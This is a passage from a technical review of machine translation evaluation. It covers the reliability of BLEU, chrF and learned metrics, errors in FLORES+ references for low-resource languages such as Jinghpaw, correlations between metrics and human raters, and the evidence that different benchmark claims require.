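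According to Kanojia and colleagues, reference-based metrics, including simple string-matching ones, were among those that agreed best with human judges in the 2025 WMT task on automated evaluation. In 2023, BLEU and chrF had ranked 28th and 29th of 32 metrics.

One likely reason is that quality estimation has become worse at separating strong systems. Kanojia and colleagues tested three such models on 25,824 rated translations from the 2025 translation task. Given two translations of the same text, the models picked the one people preferred 56% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their rankings of the systems agreed only weakly with human rankings, with an average tau of 0.29 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. Developers increasingly train systems to score well on such metrics, which would weaken the link between the scores and quality. Kanojia and colleagues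 did not run reference-based metrics on the same data, so their figures don't show how much of an advantage references gave in 2025.

### Corrections that leave the ranking alone

Even if a correction leaves a metric's ranking of systems unchanged, the metric may judge individual sentences better or worse than before. Suppose we score systems A and B on four sentences, before and after a correction:

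| Sentence | A's lead, old reference | A's lead, corrected reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | +10 | +10 |
| 3 | +10 | −10 |
| 4 | −10 | +10 |
| Average | +5 | +5 |

System A leads by 5 points both before and after the correction. If human raters prefer B's translation of sentence 3 and A's translations of the other three, the correction raises the metric's agreement with them from two sentences to four. If they prefer B's translation only on sentence 4, the correction lowers agreement from four sentences to two. Sentence-level agreement matters to anyone who uses a metric to filter training data, choose between candidate translations or find a system's errors.

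The Czech experiment gives some reason to expect that correcting FLORES helped, at least where the original was poor and the metric counts words. The most promising case is the Hausa dev set, where reviewers changed nearly two-thirds of the sentences. Rewording for naturalness is riskier. It helped rank systems in the paraphrasing study, but it may have made the academics' Czech translation a worse reference for scoring single sentences.

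Neither experiment involved a low-resource language, and the effect could differ where systems match few of the reference's words. Correcting the Tamazight references hardly changed the ranking of systems, but the metrics' agreement with human judges on the 339 corrected sentences may have risen or fallen. Only human ratings of the systems' translations could show whether it improved.

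## How much weight a benchmark score can bear for low-resource languages

The corrections described so far cover fewer than ten of the 204 languages in FLORES. For most of the others, few people have checked the references since their release, and often nobody has compared the metric used with human ratings in that language. Speakers may also accept several words or spellings where the reference has only one.

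### Fifty sentences in four languages

Taguchi and colleagues examined uncorrected text from the November 2024 release of FLORES+. They recruited one native speaker each for Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani, all with some translation experience. Each annotator compared the translations with the English, classified the errors, graded their severity and wrote a corrected version. The technical sentences slowed the work, and the researchers limited the study to the first 50 sentences of the dev set.

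| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Sentences with critical errors | Score by sentence (%) | Score by word (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70.0 | 94.1 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64.0 | 85.8 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40.0 | 70.9 |

FLORES translations had to score at least 90 before release, but Taguchi and colleagues could not find the exact formula for that score, so they wrote two of their own. The sentence-level formula gives 3 points for a correct sentence, 2 for a minor error, 1 for a major error and 0 for a critical one, then divides the total by the maximum possible. The word-level formula deducts 1, 5 or 10 points for each minor, major or critical error, then divides the total deductions by the number of words.

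All four languages fall below 90% on the sentence-based score, but Asante Twi passes on the word-based score. The sentence-based formula is much stricter. If every sentence had 20 words and one minor error, the sentence-based score would be 67% and the word-based score 95%. The study therefore doesn't show that all four languages would have failed the original check.

The Jinghpaw text scores badly under either formula. The annotator found mistranslations in 22 sentences and omissions in 20. In one sentence, the police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up, but in the Jinghpaw version they tell people to organise the houses blocking the road.

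Fifty sentences are enough for that conclusion. If they were a random sample, one correct sentence in 50 would put the share of correct sentences in the whole dev set below about 11%, with 95% confidence. But 50 sentences are too few to compare languages with similar results. The same calculation gives overlapping ranges of 40% to 67% for Asante Twi and 54% to 79% for Japanese. The first 50 sentences are also not a random sample.

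Having only one annotator is a bigger weakness, because a second might not have marked the same errors. This matters less for the 13 critical errors in Jinghpaw than for South Azerbaijani, where most of the marked errors were spellings, which vary between writers. The Japanese counts also conflict, with 34 sentences marked correct but 25 marked as containing untranslated text.

### The score for copying names

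Taguchi and colleagues also report that just copying the names from the English sentence gives an average BLEU score of 0.29. This is almost certainly out of 100, though some papers give BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.29 would be a respectable result.

In the experiment, GPT-4o listed the names in each English sentence, and the researchers used that list as the translation. They added the word "dummy" 50 times so that BLEU would not penalise the output for being short, then scored the result with SacreBLEU, which reports scores from 0 to 100. With this padding, a typical sentence could not score 29. Even if five name words in a row matched the reference, only five of the 55 words would match, and BLEU would be 6.2.

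The paper calls the scores non-trivial, but 0.29 is tiny. The English-to-Jinghpaw score of a standard NLLB model is nearly 40 times higher.

The padding also hides how much matching names can add to a real translation's score. Suppose only three words match, all from names, and two of them are adjacent. With SacreBLEU's default smoothing, which replaces zero match counts with small values, the padded output scores 1.5. A 20-word translation with the same three matches scores 4.2, close to the weakest Tamazight systems' scores for a whole test set. Most systems copy names, so this rarely changes their ranking, but it raises their scores, mainly in languages written in the Latin alphabet.

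### A model that loses on FLORES+ and wins elsewhere

Taguchi and colleagues then trained NLLB further on about 38,000 sentence pairs of Jinghpaw folktales and oral history. They tested the 1.3-billion-parameter model before and after this training on FLORES+, on unseen narratives from the same collection, and on 222 sentences of dialogue from a Jinghpaw textbook. The table gives the BLEU scores.

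| Direction and model | FLORES+ | Narratives | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jinghpaw to English, original NLLB | 13.95 | 2.29 | 16.66 |
| Jinghpaw to English, trained on narratives | 5.48 | 12.95 | 18.09 |
| English to Jinghpaw, original NLLB | 10.97 | 4.15 | 16.95 |
| English to Jinghpaw, trained on narratives | 2.26 | 12.19 | 24.41 |

A researcher who looked only at FLORES+ would discard the retrained model, although it does better on both of the other test sets. Its gain on narratives is unsurprising because it was trained on text from the same collection. The dialogue result is better evidence because neither model was trained on that text, and the gain in translation into Jinghpaw is large. But the dialogue set is small and its sentences are simple.

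Faulty references cannot explain the whole reversal. For Jinghpaw to English, only the input is flawed, yet the retrained model's FLORES+ score still fell by 61%. The change of subject matter, from news and travel to folktales, is the more likely cause. For translation into Jinghpaw, the score fell by 79%, and the poor references may account for some of this larger drop. The study does not score the models against the annotator's 50 corrected sentences, which would have tested this directly.

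### How closely metrics follow human raters

Studies of low-resource languages often use Spearman's correlation to measure how well a metric agrees with human raters. Like Kendall's tau, it compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 0.441 for AfriCOMET on their ratings for African languages.

Li and Wang later collected a larger set, in which two native speakers per language scored the output of several systems from 0 to 100. The table shows how well five metrics matched those scores for single sentences. The last column shows how well the two raters matched each other on 300 sentences that both scored.

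| Translation into | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET (2022) | MetricX-24 | SSA-COMET | Between raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hausa | 0.312 | 0.402 | 0.405 | 0.495 | 0.502 | 0.476 |
| Kikuyu | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.263 | 0.622 | 0.765 | 0.776 |
| Twi | 0.364 | 0.502 | 0.328 | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.772 |
| Yorùbá | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.349 | 0.455 | 0.558 | 0.520 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.181 | 0.414 | 0.198 | 0.378 | 0.327 | 0.580 |
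| Average of ten languages | 0.374 | 0.486 | 0.342 | 0.555 | 0.626 | 0.627 |

The standard COMET model did worse than chrF++ in eight of the ten languages and worse than BLEU on average. SSA-COMET, which Li and Wang trained on ratings of African languages, agreed with a rater about as well as a second rater did. That is close to the best any metric could do with these ratings, though SSA-COMET had the advantage of training on other scores by the same raters.

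The correlations reported for chrF++ are probably too high. To remove careless ratings, Li and Wang deleted translations with a very high human score and a very low chrF score, or the reverse, which are the cases where chrF disagrees most with human raters. In the earlier Hausa ratings, AfriCOMET's correlation was about twice that of chrF++, but in the new data the same model is only slightly ahead (0.479 against 0.402). The filter may explain part of this change, although the new data also covers more systems and a different kind of text.

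Volunteers corrected the FLORES text for four African languages, but only Hausa has usable ratings in this collection. Northern Sotho and Xitsonga are missing, and the two isiZulu raters barely agreed (correlation 0.107), so Li and Wang left isiZulu out of the test data. The raters may have disagreed because the translations into isiZulu were generally good, and translations of similar quality are harder to rank.

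SSA-COMET did worse than chrF++ only in Emakhuwa, a Mozambican language that was missing from its encoder's training text. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), by contrast, found that MetricX and COMET agreed most closely with human raters, while BLEU was close to random for Spanish to Esperanto. Neither MetricX nor COMET had trained on ratings of Esperanto translations, but COMET's encoder had trained on Esperanto text. A lack of rated translations in a language is therefore a weaker reason to distrust a learned metric than the language's absence from its encoder's training text.

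*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics with human ratings in 144 translation directions. It classed a language as high-resource if it had at least 50 million sentences of parallel text and low-resource otherwise. The table shows the average correlation within each direction. BLASER 3 is the paper's own quality estimation model.

| Metric | High to high | High to low | Low to low |
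| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.368 | 0.346 | 0.262 |
| chrF++ | 0.418 | 0.424 | 0.389 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.599 | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| xCOMET | 0.601 | 0.447 | 0.385 |
| BLASER 3 | 0.619 | 0.470 | 0.489 |

MetricX-24 leads chrF++ by 0.18 between high-resource languages, but by only 0.04 for translation from a high-resource into a low-resource language, the usual direction for FLORES references. Even this comparison favors the learned metrics, because the researchers tried several versions of each one and reported the best. Their low-resource group also includes many languages with a fair amount of text, so the results may be worse for languages with the least text.

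Simple metrics also did surprisingly well in the 2025 WMT evaluation of metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliably each metric picked the better of two translation systems, averaged over 14 language pairs with references. chrF scored 0.789, BLEU 0.770 and the 2022 version of COMET 0.709. COMET scored lower partly because some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on metrics like it. Without those systems, COMET rose to 0.770, while chrF hardly changed.

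Neither English to Maasai, one of the lowest-resource pairs in that evaluation, nor English to Italian had references in time. Averaged over these two pairs, the quality estimation model CometKiwi scored 0.517 at ranking systems. A control model that takes only the translation as input, and so cannot check whether the meaning is right, scored 0.593.

### Penalising output in the wrong language

Learned metrics can give good scores to output in the wrong language, which systems with little training in the target language often produce. For Meta's *BOUQuET* benchmark, Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues (2025) commissioned original sentences in seven languages other than English, including dialogue, social media posts and fiction, for volunteers to translate into further languages. The dataset card recommends chrF++ and MetricX as the default metrics. To address the wrong-language problem, it recommends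 adjusting MetricX with a language identifier such as GlotLID for difficult target languages.

Alastruey and colleagues explain the adjustment. They multiply each score by GlotLID's confidence that the output is in the target language. MetricX counts errors, so lower is better, and they first convert it to a scale on which 1 is best:

adjusted score = (1 − √(MetricX / 25)) × confidence in the target language

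In the Kazakh example described earlier, MetricX-24 gave a fluent Russian text an error score of 1.65 and a correct Kazakh translation 2.58. Converted so that higher is better, these are 0.74 and 0.68, so the Russian text still scores better. If GlotLID is 1% confident that the Russian text is Kazakh and 98% confident that the Kazakh translation is, multiplying each score by that confidence gives 0.01 for the Russian text and 0.67 for the Kazakh translation.

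Across all directions, the adjustment raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.481 to 0.505 for MetricX with both source and reference, and from 0.474 to 0.523 for BLASER 3, which uses no reference. The correlation for chrF++ fell slightly, from 0.414 to 0.404, presumably because text in the wrong language already shares few letter sequences with the reference.

The adjustment depends on how accurate the language identifier is. Metrics did especially badly for English to Egyptian Arabic, where raters marked down output in Modern Standard Arabic. A multiplier helps there only if the identifier can tell the two apart in a short sentence. If the identifier confuses close relatives such as Tsonga and Xichangana, the multiplier may lower the scores of correct translations.

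### Several correct words and one reference

A reference uses one wording, but speakers of a language that is still being standardised may accept several. If a Tamazight reference uses "fk" for "to give" and a system writes "uc", another of the five verbs for it in the official dictionaries, BLEU and TER count a wrong word. chrF gives "uc" no credit as a match for "fk" because the two words share no letters.

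Öktem and colleagues describe such variants as "legitimate competing forms", and their correction shows how hard it is to choose between them. Under the official grammar, masculine nouns generally begin with a, u or i, but the dictionaries from the same institute include "ssinima" for cinema. The correctors followed the grammar and changed "ssinima" to "asinima". A system that uses "ssinima" therefore matches the old reference but gets no credit for that word under the new one.

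The loss can be larger than the gaps between systems. Suppose one word in ten has two accepted forms, and two equally good systems consistently use different ones. By the estimate in the section on BLEU, the system that uses the reviser's forms might score 9.0 and the other about 6.9. The best and worst ready-made systems for English to Tamazight are less than 3 BLEU points apart.

Some English terms have no established translation. Taguchi and colleagues' Jinghpaw annotator knew no accepted word for a pit stop in motor racing. The annotator also knew none for spring, because the region where people speak Jinghpaw does not have four seasons. In South Azerbaijani, the translator put the name of a racing car, "Black Beauty", into native words, while the annotator preferred to spell out the English sounds. Careful translators would often choose differently in such cases.

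A second reference by someone who uses other accepted forms reduces the problem, since BLEU can count a match with either. Revisers could also publish a list of the variants they consider correct, so software can convert them to one form in both the output and the reference. Both require speakers' time.

### Five claims and what each one needs

The claims that researchers base on benchmark scores need very different amounts of evidence. The table starts with the claim that needs least.

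| Claim | What to report with the score |
| --- | --- |
| System A is much better than system B on one version of the benchmark | The FLORES+ release, the metric settings, and scores from both an overlap metric and a learned one |
| A is slightly better than B | All of the above, a significance test, and native speakers' ratings of a sample |
| A is better than a system in an earlier paper | New scores for the earlier system's output, or for a rerun of the system, against the same release |
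| A translates into one language better than into another | Human ratings in both languages under the same instructions |
| A is good enough for a particular use | Ratings by qualified readers on texts of the kind people will translate |

Metrics work best when systems differ widely in quality. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics with expert ratings of translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek. The correlation reached 0.85 on a text whose translations varied widely in quality. The overall correlations came entirely from this text, and the metrics could not distinguish between good translations.

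A large gap can still mislead if one system's training data shares the reference's conventions or subject matter. The original NLLB model led the retrained one by 8.7 BLEU points on FLORES+ for English to Jinghpaw but trailed it on both other test sets. The gap supports a claim only about news and travel articles in the reference's variety of the language. A developer may also have tuned a system to the metric. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that one system came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters.

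*AfriScience-MT* (2026) reports chrF alongside the learned metric SSA-COMET because a high SSA-COMET score with a low chrF score can indicate a fluent translation that misses the meaning. A correct translation that uses another accepted spelling can produce the same pattern, so someone has to read the output.

When two systems score close together on a metric, their order is weak evidence of which one people would prefer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude. In Fongbe, a language of Benin, human raters scored GPT-4o and Claude almost identically, at 1.05 and 1.03, while their BLEU scores were 1.87 and 4.97. A gap of 3 BLEU points, which many papers would present as clear progress, therefore corresponded to almost no difference in human ratings. The paper reports perfect agreement between the human and BLEU rankings,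 but in its own figures the lower two systems swap places, which makes the correlation 0.5. In Hausa, the metrics ranked Claude first, but the raters preferred GPT-4o. Three systems are too few to estimate how often such disagreements happen.

Human ratings can show whether a small gap in scores reflects a difference in quality, which a significance test cannot, and they can be inexpensive. Li and Wang paid about $590 for 3,300 ratings, or 18 cents each. At that rate, two raters could score 200 sentences from each of two systems for about $145. For some languages, finding qualified raters is harder than paying them. The raters should not know which system produced which translation, and the paper should report how often they agreed.

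Scores from different FLORES releases are not comparable unless someone rescores the outputs, as the Norwegian results showed. The exception is a wide lead in a language whose references changed very little according to the changelog, as in the Northern Sotho devtest set. If a paper does not name the release, readers should assume its scores are not comparable. Publishing the system outputs with the paper lets others rescore them after the next correction.

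Comparisons between languages have even less support, because every correlation quoted in this section compares translations within one translation direction. A metric can rank translations well within Hausa and within Twi and still score Hausa higher for the same quality. BLEU penalises languages with long words more heavily, COMET's scores depend on how well its encoder knows the language, and the references differ in quality, with 27 correct sentences for Asante Twi and 1 for Jinghpaw. Averaging a system's scores over 200 languages combines all these differences. It is safer to report the gain over the same baseline in each language and the number of languages in which the system improved.

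Translation into English avoids part of the problem, because the references are always the same. But a low score for Jinghpaw to English may mean that the system translates Jinghpaw badly or that the Jinghpaw source text is wrong.

No benchmark score shows that a system is good enough to use. A clinic or a court needs to know how the system handles its own texts, not news and travel guides. Metrics also penalise errors in a single important word too lightly. In an example from Alastruey and colleagues, a Swedish sentence about cucumbers was translated into an English one about tomatoes. Under their instructions, raters should give it 2 out of 5, but the automatic metrics penalised the mistake less.

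The same researchers had to stop collecting ratings for several directions with extremely low-resource languages after more than 80% of the translations in the first batch got the lowest possible score. They had used automatic metrics to choose the strongest of their own systems and the strongest outside competitor for each direction.
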